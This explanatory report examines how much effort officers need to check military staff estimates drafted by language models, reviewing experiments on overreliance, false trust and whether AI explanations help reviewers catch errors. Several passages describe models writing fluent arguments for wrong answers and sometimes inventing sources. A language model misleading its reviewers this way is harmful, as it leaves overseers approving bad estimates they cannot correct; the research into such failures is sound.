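# Checking AI-Drafted Military Staff Estimates: What It Costs and Whether the AI's Explanations Help

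## What a staff estimate is and what it means to check one

A staff estimate is a military staff section's assessment of how the situation in its field, such as supply, terrain or the enemy, affects what the commander can do. Officers have traditionally compiled these estimates themselves from reports, maps and reference tables. Since December 2025 the US military has given its personnel language models, which are programs that generate text in response to written requests. A language model can draft an estimate quickly and attach a written reason to each figure, but an officer still has to check whether the draft is right. Anyone who must act on the estimate has reason to ask how much time and effort this checking takes, and whether the model's reasons help the officer or only make the draft more convincing. No experiment found so far measures officers checking real AI-drafted estimates.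 Researchers have studied other people checking AI answers on other tasks, so applying their findings to staff officers requires inference.

### The staff and its estimates

No commander can follow fuel stocks, the state of the bridges and the latest enemy sightings all at once. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains that armies therefore divide the work among staff sections, which each track part of the information and pass judgements up to the commander. In a US Army division, the sections are numbered. The intelligence section, G-2, writes the enemy estimate and works with engineers who specialise in terrain data to write the terrain estimate. The logistics section, G-4, writes the supply estimate. The operations section, G-3, keeps its own estimate and turns all the sections' work into plans. Battalions and brigades use the letter S in place of G, joint headquarters use J, and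 NATO headquarters follow the same numbering. British officers use "the estimate" more broadly, for the whole process by which a commander and staff make a plan.

A running estimate is a staff estimate that the section keeps up to date. Army doctrine gives it two purposes: to establish whether the current operation is going as the commander intends, and whether the force can support the operations planned next. Staffs develop it during planning and, under the Army guidance in *Exercising Command and Control*, should keep updating it through preparation and execution, but many do not. The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022) criticizes staffs for setting their running estimates aside after the first analysis, which leaves later decisions based on old figures.

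Staff estimates feed a seven-step planning process. The Department of the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual since superseded, lists the steps in an order that The Lightning Press, a publisher of guides for staff officers, still follows: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, then the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and finally the writing of orders. Courses of action are the candidate plans that the staff prepares for the commander. The staff develops the estimates during mission analysis, and every later step draws on them. If the logistics section understates the fuel requirement, the staff may develop a course of action that the trucks cannot support, and a war game played with the same figure will not reveal the error. If the section overstates the requirement, the staff may discard a workable plan before comparing it with the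 others.

The officer who heads a section is responsible for its estimate. A chief of staff (in a battalion or brigade, the executive officer) supervises the sections, and the commander is responsible for the decision, including how much risk to accept. A language model bears none of this responsibility, so an officer who briefs a figure that a model drafted is as responsible for it as if a sergeant had worked it out on paper.

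### The language models that staffs have in late 2026

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for generative AI, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez). On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's chatbot, and Grok for Government, from Starshield AI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude is missing from the site because of a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon intends ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning and logistics. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that the site has more than 1.7 million users, out of over 3 million personnel. That figure counts everyone who has joined the platform, so it doesn't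 measure how many have drafted a staff estimate there.

All of these models are approved for controlled unclassified information, which Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, describes as sensitive government information that is not classified but still needs specific safeguards. This approval corresponds to Impact Level 5 on the Pentagon's cloud security scale, and secret data needs Impact Level 6. An officer may therefore ask ChatGPT Mil for help with an unclassified fuel table but may not paste in a secret intelligence report, which limits its use for enemy estimates more than for other staff estimates.

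The Pentagon is trying to remove the limit. Its Department of War release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced terms with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their systems on classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that some of the companies had not yet settled the details when the announcement came out. How to do this was evidently still undecided in the autumn. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* describes a memorandum of 27 October in which Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, asked an advisory board to study the question.

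A logistics estimate can run into the same barrier when it is more sensitive than the data behind it. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom, who imagined an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness figures and deployment plans, each properly protected. If someone asked which units were likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, the system could combine these sources into an assessment more sensitive than any of them. Lee's case is hypothetical, and he works for a security vendor, but the assessment he describes is very close to an ordinary logistics estimate.

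COA-GPT, a research testbed from the Army Research Laboratory, generates and compares whole courses of action. It is not available to staffs for daily work. DVIDS, the military's media service, reported its use in July 2026 at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, and has left for later work the question of how generative AI changes a planning staff's responsibilities. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, also treats the system as experimental and warns planners against relying too heavily on metrics and algorithmic output. Trials of AI planning tools have so far measured how fast the tools work and how many of their plans are valid, but not how often a reviewer catches the invalid ones.

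### Four layers of an estimate

Suppose a language model drafts the following for a battalion that must move overnight to a new assembly area. All the figures are invented.

> Forty tracked vehicles are ready to move. Four fuel trucks are available, each carrying 2,500 gallons. The march will take eight hours, and each vehicle will burn 30 gallons an hour. The battalion needs 9,600 gallons to arrive with as much fuel in its vehicles as it had at the start, and the trucks carry 10,000. Fuel supports this course of action, and the risk is low.

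The first two sentences give input facts, which someone could verify this afternoon by inspecting the vehicle park. The third contains assumptions. Nobody can observe tonight's march yet, and 30 gallons an hour is a planning factor, a standard rate for computing requirements, which may not suit this road in this weather. A calculation follows: 40 vehicles × 30 gallons × 8 hours = 9,600 gallons. The last two sentences are judgement, because no formula converts a margin of 400 gallons into "low" risk.

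An error can sit in any of the four.

| Layer | A possible error | The true position | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input facts | One of the four trucks is under repair | 7,500 gallons on hand, 2,100 too few | A call to the maintenance section |
| Assumptions | A detour stretches the march to ten hours | 12,000 gallons needed, 2,000 too few | A look at the route, or a second run with a longer march |
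| Calculation | The draft gives the need as 6,900 gallons | A margin of 400 gallons, where the draft implies 3,100 | Doing the multiplication again |
| Judgement | The draft rates the risk as low | The margin covers 20 minutes of driving | An experienced logistician's opinion |

A reader can spot only the multiplication error from the text itself. The sentence about four trucks reads the same whether the battalion has four or three. The judgement that the risk is low is harder still to check, because every number behind it may be correct. The column burns 1,200 gallons an hour, so a wrong turn and half an hour of finding the way back would use at least 600 gallons, more than the 400 to spare. Even so, logistics officers might disagree about the risk, and one who knows of a supply point along the road might still call it low.

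Analysts were given bad input facts long before language models existed. Gallitelli recounts that American units in Vietnam inflated their counts of enemy dead to please their superiors. Analysts who based statistics on those counts could calculate everything correctly and still mislead the people they worked for.

Terrain and enemy estimates have the same layers in different proportions. A terrain estimate might take a bridge's load limit from a survey, assume dry ground, calculate how long a column needs to cross, and conclude that tanks can use the valley. In an enemy estimate, many of the "facts" are reports that somebody has already interpreted, and the conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about the enemy's intentions and less on arithmetic.

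Field Manual 5-0, the Army's planning manual, covers most of this in its list of what belongs in a running estimate: facts, assumptions, the status of friendly forces, enemy activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risk. The list has no separate heading for the calculation. In *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Major John Harrell and three colleagues from the Army's Mission Command Training Program want staffs to go further and lead with the conclusions. If 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, they argue, the commander needs the nine. The staff should keep the rest ready and "show their work" on request so that others can verify it.

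That is sensible advice for commanders who get briefings full of raw data, and it works as long as the presenting officer did the calculations. An officer presenting a model's draft may have only the model's written reasons to show.

### What it means to check one

The written reasons a language model gives for a figure or judgement are its rationale. In the fuel example, the rationale might explain where the 30 gallons came from and why eight hours is a fair guess for the march. When an estimate includes a rationale, "checking the estimate" can mean several jobs.

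Checking the answer means comparing the 9,600 gallons with something outside the draft, such as what the battalion burned on its last march of that length. The officer can do this without reading the rationale. Checking the reasons means reading the rationale to see whether each statement is true and whether the next one follows from it. Redoing the work means setting the draft aside, producing a second estimate from the original reports and comparing the two. The second estimate is also an independent check if the person producing it has not seen the first answer or the first reviewer's verdict. Otherwise the first number may influence the second.

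These jobs can give different results on the same draft. Suppose the model had used a march of five hours at 48 gallons an hour per vehicle. Forty vehicles would still need 9,600 gallons, and a comparison with the last march would show no error. If the commander then chose a longer route that took ten hours, an officer who reused the 48-gallon rate would ask for 19,200 gallons when 12,000 would be enough. A reader with some knowledge of the vehicles could have caught the wrong rate by reading the model's reasons. The missing truck is the opposite case. Every step of the rationale follows from the one before, so a reader who tests only the logic will pass an estimate that leaves the battalion 2,100 gallons short.

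The jobs also differ in how much work they take. Production cost is the time and effort a competent person needs to produce the estimate without AI. Checking cost is the time, effort and access needed to find out whether a given estimate is right. The definition includes access because an officer with no account on the secret network cannot confirm a classified enemy count, however much time they have. Checking sometimes takes far less work than production, as with the multiplication, and sometimes almost as much, as when somebody has to count the vehicles again to be sure of the number.

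Claims of time saved often leave out the time spent checking. MeriTalk reports that Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an AI agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The 100 hours are production time. The Army has saved 85 hours only if the remaining 15 include all the checking the work needs.

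War on the Rocks argues for smaller staffs equipped with AI but concedes that officers may come to trust polished output that they did not build and cannot easily check. The result is usually called overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. A check can be measured by its detection rate, the share of wrong estimates that it exposes. This rate depends on which errors are present. For example, repeating the multiplication exposes every arithmetic error but does not reveal that trucks are missing.

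Detection rate and overreliance both differ from accuracy. If five of 100 drafts are wrong, an officer who approves all of them unread will be right 95 times, with a detection rate of zero and overreliance in all five cases where it was possible. An officer who rejects every draft will catch all five errors but also reject 95 good drafts, so a detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. An experiment that reports only how often people and an AI together reached the right answer can hide either habit.

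## When people check an AI's explanation instead of trusting it

Early experiments gave little evidence that explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Designers had hoped they would, since a reader who sees a bad reason ought to doubt the answer it supports. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people three sets of problems and an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to that gain, and they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

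Some researchers attributed overreliance on AI to cognitive biases: any explanation raises people's trust, and seeing an answer first biases their own judgement towards it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people accept wrong answers partly because checking takes too much work for what they gain. If so, an explanation that makes checking easy enough should reduce overreliance.

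### Doing, checking or accepting

A person who receives an AI's answer can do the task alone, check the answer, or accept it without checking. The first two take time and mental effort. Accepting takes almost none, but the person bears the consequences when the AI is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow from behavioural economics the idea that people weigh the drawbacks of each option against its benefits, often without being aware of it, and choose the one that seems most worthwhile. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking seem more worthwhile than accepting.

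Many explanations save the reader no work. Suppose an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its figure by listing the ingredients. To check the figure, the reader has to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which is about as hard as judging the whole meal. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study also failed to save work. One task, judging whether a text was favourable, may have been too easy for an explanation to save any effort. Another used questions from a law school admission test, whose explanations may have been too hard to follow. This is a guess made after the fact, because Bansal and colleagues did not set out to vary the effort.

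In an early version of the research, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) stated most directly that people rely too much on an AI when checking its answer takes a lot of effort compared with doing the task by hand. To test this, the researchers needed a task whose difficulty they could control.

### The maze experiments

The experiments used mazes because a larger maze takes longer to solve but needs no expert knowledge. Each maze had one starting point and four possible exits, only one of them correct. The "AI" was a simulation with prepared answers, which named the correct exit 80% of the time. In pilot trials, people working alone found the correct exit 83.5% of the time. Someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong AI answer a quarter of the time. The participants were online workers in the United States, and in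 most of the studies they were paid a flat $4 for about 20 minutes. They practised with feedback and then worked without it, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

Five studies used 731 people in all. In Study 1, 340 people solved easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50) mazes. Half saw only the AI's choice of exit, and the others also saw a highlighted path from the start to that exit. The researchers predicted that the path would reduce overreliance in medium and hard mazes, but they found a clear reduction only in the hard ones.

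Study 2 tested whether the form of the explanation mattered. Another 170 people received the AI's path as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which they had to trace on the maze. They overrelied on the AI more than people who saw the highlighted path in Study 1. A comparison the researchers had not planned in advance found no difference between written directions and no explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), the university's own account of the work, describes checking the directions as no simpler than solving the maze.

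The paper's tables give differences estimated by a statistical model, and the percentages are in charts. A positive number below means more overreliance in the first condition than in the second. According to the model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies within the interval.

| Study | Conditions compared | Mazes | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exit only, against highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
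| 1 | Exit only, against highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Exit only, against highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | Written directions, against highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Written directions, against highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 4 | Exit only, against highlighted path | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent, against 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

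The paper does not state the unit, but it appears to be the logarithm of the odds. If so, the 1.74 for hard mazes means that the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the path as with it. For example, this would be the difference if people accepted a wrong exit 71% of the time without the path and 30% of the time with it.

The interval for the easy mazes is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the hard mazes, so the result doesn't establish "no difference", which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues read it. The medium-maze result suggests a benefit but doesn't establish one. The researchers also gave the hard mazes to different people and analysed them separately, so they never directly tested whether the benefit grew with difficulty. The evidence for a benefit in the hard mazes is stronger, because Study 4 found it again with new participants.

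Study 3 tested how far overreliance could fall on hard mazes, adding 31 people to the groups from the earlier studies. For 16 of them, the highlighted path stopped wherever the AI's route went through a wall. This reduced overreliance compared with showing only the exit, but did not clearly reduce it compared with showing an ordinary highlighted path. For the other 15, the path continued beyond the wall in blue, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. That is encouraging, but a larger group might well include someone who missed the blue section.

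Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced overreliance in Study 4, where 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. A staff officer has far more at stake, which might encourage checking, but may also have far less time. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study of clinicians who had no time to engage with explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been validated.

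Study 5 measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggested exit and earning fewer, starting at 50, for solving it with an explanation as well. The offer changed after each choice until the person had almost no preference between the two options. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most, but the pattern fits the theory, because someone who meant to accept the AI's exit regardless would have little reason to give up pay for a path.

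### Explanations that always exposed the error

All these results depend on the fact that whenever the AI named a wrong exit, the path that came with it crossed a wall. A participant who followed the path carefully was therefore certain to find any error, and could safely accept the answer if the path reached the exit without crossing a wall. The researchers designed the task this way so that poor explanations would not confuse the results, and they acknowledge that real AI systems do not provide such ideal explanations.

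The rationale for a staff estimate gives no such guarantee. In the fuel example, an officer could check every step and find no error, even though one of the trucks was under repair.

The written directions exposed the error, because they described the same path through the same wall, but they didn't help. An explanation can therefore expose an error that still takes too much work to find. A language model's rationale for a staff estimate is also text that the reader has to compare with a map, a table or a report, so in that respect it resembles the directions more than the highlighted path. The resemblance is only partial, and other experiments have tested explanations that language models wrote.

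The blue path has a different limitation. Software that turns the path blue at a wall must already detect that the path is illegal, so it could simply reject the answer. The 15 people saw something closer to an alarm than an explanation. Staffs can build such alarms for some errors, such as a fuel total that doesn't match the multiplication behind it, but only where a program has the information to detect them.

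Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tested their idea in two reading studies. People answered questions about either one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The effect did not look large, so the researchers stopped with far fewer participants than planned and did not report the figures. They think the effect was not larger because many participants skimmed for key words, which made five paragraphs hardly more work than one. They may be right, but the published support still comes from mazes, and the attempt that most resembled reading a staff document produced no usable result.

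### Laborious tasks and ambiguous ones

A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one correct exit and its walls are easy to recognise. Other tasks are difficult because the evidence fits more than one answer. For example, an analyst may read three reports about an enemy battalion in a minute and still be unable to tell whether it is preparing to attack or withdraw.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested answers to all the participants. For 97 of them, it also highlighted the words that counted most for and against its suggestion.

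The researchers measured how difficult each biography was by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8.

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 60% choose the most popular answer, the score is 0.5.

The measurements come from fourteen biographies on which the AI was wrong. In one of the easiest, the AI called a woman a professor when the biography said she began her teaching career at an elementary school. In one of the hardest, it called a psychologist a professor when she had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years, so a sensible reader might well agree with the AI.

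The table below shows how often people agreed with the AI's wrong answer, in percentages converted from the coefficients Zhang and colleagues published. The "no AI" column shows how often people chose that same answer without seeing the AI's.

| Biographies | No AI | AI's answer only | Answer and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard | 51% | 74% | 77% |

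Highlighting seems to have helped on the easy biographies but not on the hard ones. The overall decline in benefit as difficulty rose was statistically significant (p = 0.039). However, none of the three differences between the last two columns was significant on its own, and the easy and hard groups contained only three biographies each, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that highlighting made matters worse on the hard ones. The 77% also overstates how many participants the AI misled there, because half would have given its wrong answer anyway.

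Explanations helped with the hardest mazes, but with biographies they helped on the easiest ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two experiments tested different kinds of difficulty, which would explain the different results. Someone lost in a large maze doesn't know the right exit but can recognize a wrong path. A reader unsure whether a biography describes a psychologist or a professor, however, has nothing to test the AI's answer against. If the AI highlights the word "research", the reader learns why it chose "professor" but not whether it chose correctly.

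This is a reasonable way to reconcile the findings, but neither experiment proves it, because they used different explanations as well as different tasks. The highlighted path was a complete argument for the exit, while the highlighted words showed only which parts of the text had influenced the AI. A fuller argument might have helped with the difficult biographies or persuaded more people to accept the wrong answer.

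Most staff estimates involve both laborious tasks, such as adding up the fuel for six companies over three days, and ambiguous ones, such as deciding whether the resulting margin makes the risk "low". If the laboratory results carry over to headquarters, a rationale could help a reviewer check the fuel total but not judge the risk.

### Why most explanations do not allow verification

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. They say it matters much less, for a single decision, whether the explanation faithfully reports how the AI reached its answer.

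Mazes suit this rule unusually well. Fok and Weld compare them to NP-complete problems, a class of computer science problems whose solutions can take an enormous search to find but are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may mean trying a vast number of combinations, but checking one only means looking at each link.

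A quick check can make even a poor AI useful. In one example, a person who classifies images correctly 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can tell perfectly from the AI's explanations which of its answers are right, they can accept those and classify the remaining images alone. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82%. That is two more correct answers per hundred images than the person would get alone, and the person must check a hundred explanations to get them.

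In most of the tasks researchers have studied, the explanation does not let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task, and judge that the explanation allowed verification in five. In all five, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but there people did as well with only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. These results fit the theory closely, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves when the results were already public, and one of the five successes is the maze research that helped inspire the theory. Their list is a good reason to take the rule seriously, but an independent test would have to classify the explanations before anyone knew whether they had worked.

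Highlighting source text can let a reader verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader may be reassured and miss the closing verdict that the film was terrible. A rationale that quotes a bridge's load limit from an engineer survey resembles the Einstein case, if the survey is still correct. One that quotes three reports in support of an expected attack is closer to the film review, because a fourth report may contradict them.

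Checking an explanation may also let a reader confirm the AI's answer but not refute it. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, its argument has failed, but another path to the same exit might still exist. A reader who finds a bad reason may therefore have to do the task from the beginning to find out whether the answer is wrong.

Fok and Weld expect the benefit to disappear if the question changes slightly, for example if the AI must say which of three exits is nearest. A valid path to one exit proves that it is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. They conjecture that the explanation would help only if it gave the shortest path to each of the three exits, though they did not test this in their paper. Staff planners face similar questions. If a model recommends the quickest of three supply routes but describes only that route, the officer still has to compare it with the other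 two.

Some answers cannot be checked in time. Whether a released prisoner will reoffend, or what an enemy commander will decide next week, depends partly on events that no file contains. Checking also requires a reader who knows enough about the task to recognise a correct solution. A logistics officer may catch a wrong fuel rate that an officer from another branch misses.

Fok and Weld also criticise how researchers usually count overreliance. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would judge the strategy rather than the single outcome. On that view, an officer who approved a wrong estimate may still have divided their time well. But the commander still faces the consequences of the wrong estimate, so the number of errors that get through is worth measuring.

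### Whether cheap checking is enough

The evidence does not fully support the claim that explanations help *only* when checking an answer takes less effort than doing the task. Short biographies take little effort to read, so highlighting words in them could not have saved much, yet the highlights seem to have reduced overreliance on the easy biographies. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes another possible exception. In one of its two experiments, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. They received the AI's suggestion with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, and full ones reduced it more.

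Fixing a short sentence is probably not much harder than checking someone else's correction, so it may be better to compare checking with the explanation to checking without it. A reader who knows the grammar rule can use a reminder of it to spot a bad correction, even if the reminder saves only a few seconds. The result is also evidence against hiding part of an explanation to make people think for themselves, at least where the full explanation is easy to check.

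There is better evidence that making answers easy to check is not enough to stop people accepting wrong ones. In the mazes, the ordinary highlighted path exposed every error, yet some people still accepted wrong exits until the blue path made the errors impossible to overlook. Even on the easy biographies with highlighted words, people agreed with about one wrong answer in eight. The bonuses in Study 4 showed that motivation also matters, but researchers can't yet say which people benefit most from explanations. In the 2025 experiments, people who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from them. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no such difference in hard mazes, and an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes suggested that these people gained less.

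*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2026) proposes a way to tell these failures apart. It values an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, and separates three quantities: the best result anyone could achieve with the explanation, the part of that result people don't already achieve without it, and the actual improvement when people receive it. The maze directions and the highlighted path described the same route, so a reader with unlimited patience would have gained the same from either, but real people used them differently. The explanations for the hard biographies may have failed for another reason, since even a patient reader could learn little from the highlighted words about which profession was correct. Rewriting an explanation may fix the first problem, but the second needs different information.

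For a laborious task, then, an explanation seems to reduce overreliance only if checking takes little effort. The explanation must also show the error to a reader who knows enough to recognise it and has the time and a reason to look.

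## How explanations written by language models change reviewers' judgement

A language model asked to defend a wrong answer will usually write a fluent argument for it. In the maze studies, the highlighted path ran into a wall whenever the AI was wrong, but a written rationale can read smoothly and still support a false conclusion. Reviewers are most at risk of being misled when they cannot work out the answer themselves.

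### Judging answers that people could not work out

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied reviewers in that position. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and recruited high school graduates online, who knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. The language model DeepSeek R1 supplied the answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 for about 20 minutes' work, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

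There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. A second also read an argument for the answer, of up to 250 words, which a different model had written afterwards. A third read up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 words against it. The fourth group saw R1's full reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers, and the fifth saw a summary of the trace.

The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

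false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

Overreliance is the number of these same errors divided by the number of wrong answers people saw. The table gives both measures, along with accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct.

| What people saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
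| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Their figures don't support this, because the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. In a footnote, they attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but the other four groups had the same limitation.

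People who saw the one-sided argument did accept more wrong answers. If each group had judged 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people who saw only the answer would have accepted about 60 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the argument would have accepted about 74 and 58. False trust fell because most of the additional answers they accepted were right. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from accepting a bad answer compared with rejecting a sound one. A commander might prefer to have the staff redo 14 sound estimates if that stopped four bad ones.

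The full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that such explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

### Arguments for and against the answer

People who read arguments for and against an answer accepted exactly as many answers as people who read no explanation, but they accepted about seven more right answers in every hundred and seven fewer wrong ones. If the arguments against had only made people more doubtful, they should also have accepted fewer right answers.

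Reviewers who read full reasoning traces had the same accuracy, 60.4%, and their false trust was only one point higher. The argument for the two-sided format therefore depends on which mistakes it prevents. Its readers accepted 47% of wrong answers, compared with 54% for readers of the traces, but readers of the traces rejected fewer right answers.

These differences could easily be due to chance. The results section reports no significance tests, and each group made only about 200 judgements. Treating those judgements as independent, a rough calculation gives a range from a 3-point loss in accuracy to a 16-point gain for two-sided arguments compared with the answer alone. The true uncertainty is larger because each person made eight of the judgements. People in the two-sided group also had up to twice as much to read as those who saw one argument, so the extra text may have affected their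 accuracy as well as the disagreement.

The published example shows another weakness. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer warned that someone might misapply the symmetry rule or get a sign wrong in a later step, though R1 had made neither mistake. A similar argument against a fuel estimate would warn that 30 gallons an hour might be too low, which is true of any fuel estimate. A warning that the maintenance section has listed one of the four trucks as under repair would be far more useful, but a model can write that only if it has the maintenance record.

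The benefit also seemed to depend on what the reader knew. Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem.

| Participant's own view | Answer only | For and against | Full reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
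| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 56.7% | 58.9% |

The percentages show accuracy. People who might have solved the problem with more time were most accurate with two-sided arguments, while those who could not solve it at all were most accurate with full traces. People who thought they knew the answer were less accurate with either than with no explanation. An experienced logistician might likewise abandon a sound judgement after reading a list of possible objections. But the paper doesn't give the size of these subgroups, and splitting groups of 25 three ways leaves too little data to support a rule.

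Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, more than any other format, although a different model had written that argument. They said the same of the full traces in only 56.5% of cases. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they did not. The difference may be because traces that led to wrong answers were often harder to follow. Asking officers whether they liked the rationales would therefore tell a headquarters little about whether the rationales helped them catch errors.

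### Sources and visible contradictions

The participants in that experiment could consult only the AI's text. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave people links to outside sources and tested whether the links changed the effect of explanations.

The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. They looked for sources to confirm what they read, and they trusted the model less when its answers contradicted each other. In the main experiment, 308 online workers in the United States each answered eight questions that had two possible answers, with help from a fictional model named Theta. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Its replies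 came with or without an explanation, and with or without three web links.

| What people saw | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that most people could not answer from memory, and most of the pilot group got these questions wrong, so the wrong answer may often have seemed more plausible.

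In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations raised agreement with the AI's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by about 5. The one-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, raising agreement by 14 and 4 points. On Kim and colleagues' figures, adding an explanation would increase the overall share of correct final answers whenever the AI was right more than about 30% of the time. Explanations can therefore increase both average accuracy and overreliance.

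Sources raised people's agreement with Theta's right answers and cut agreement with its wrong ones by 10 points, even though people clicked on a link in only about 28% of cases. Sources added little time to each question, about half a minute when Theta was wrong and 11 seconds when it was right. Forty-five participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its answer conflicted with the linked pages.

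Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of this benefit, and agreement with wrong answers went back up to 76.9%, possibly because people felt less need to open the links after reading a satisfying explanation. They did click slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The links also worked under favourable conditions. The researchers looked through them and found them all real and relevant, and generally accurate. But language models sometimes invent sources, and an officer may not have access to the report a rationale cites.

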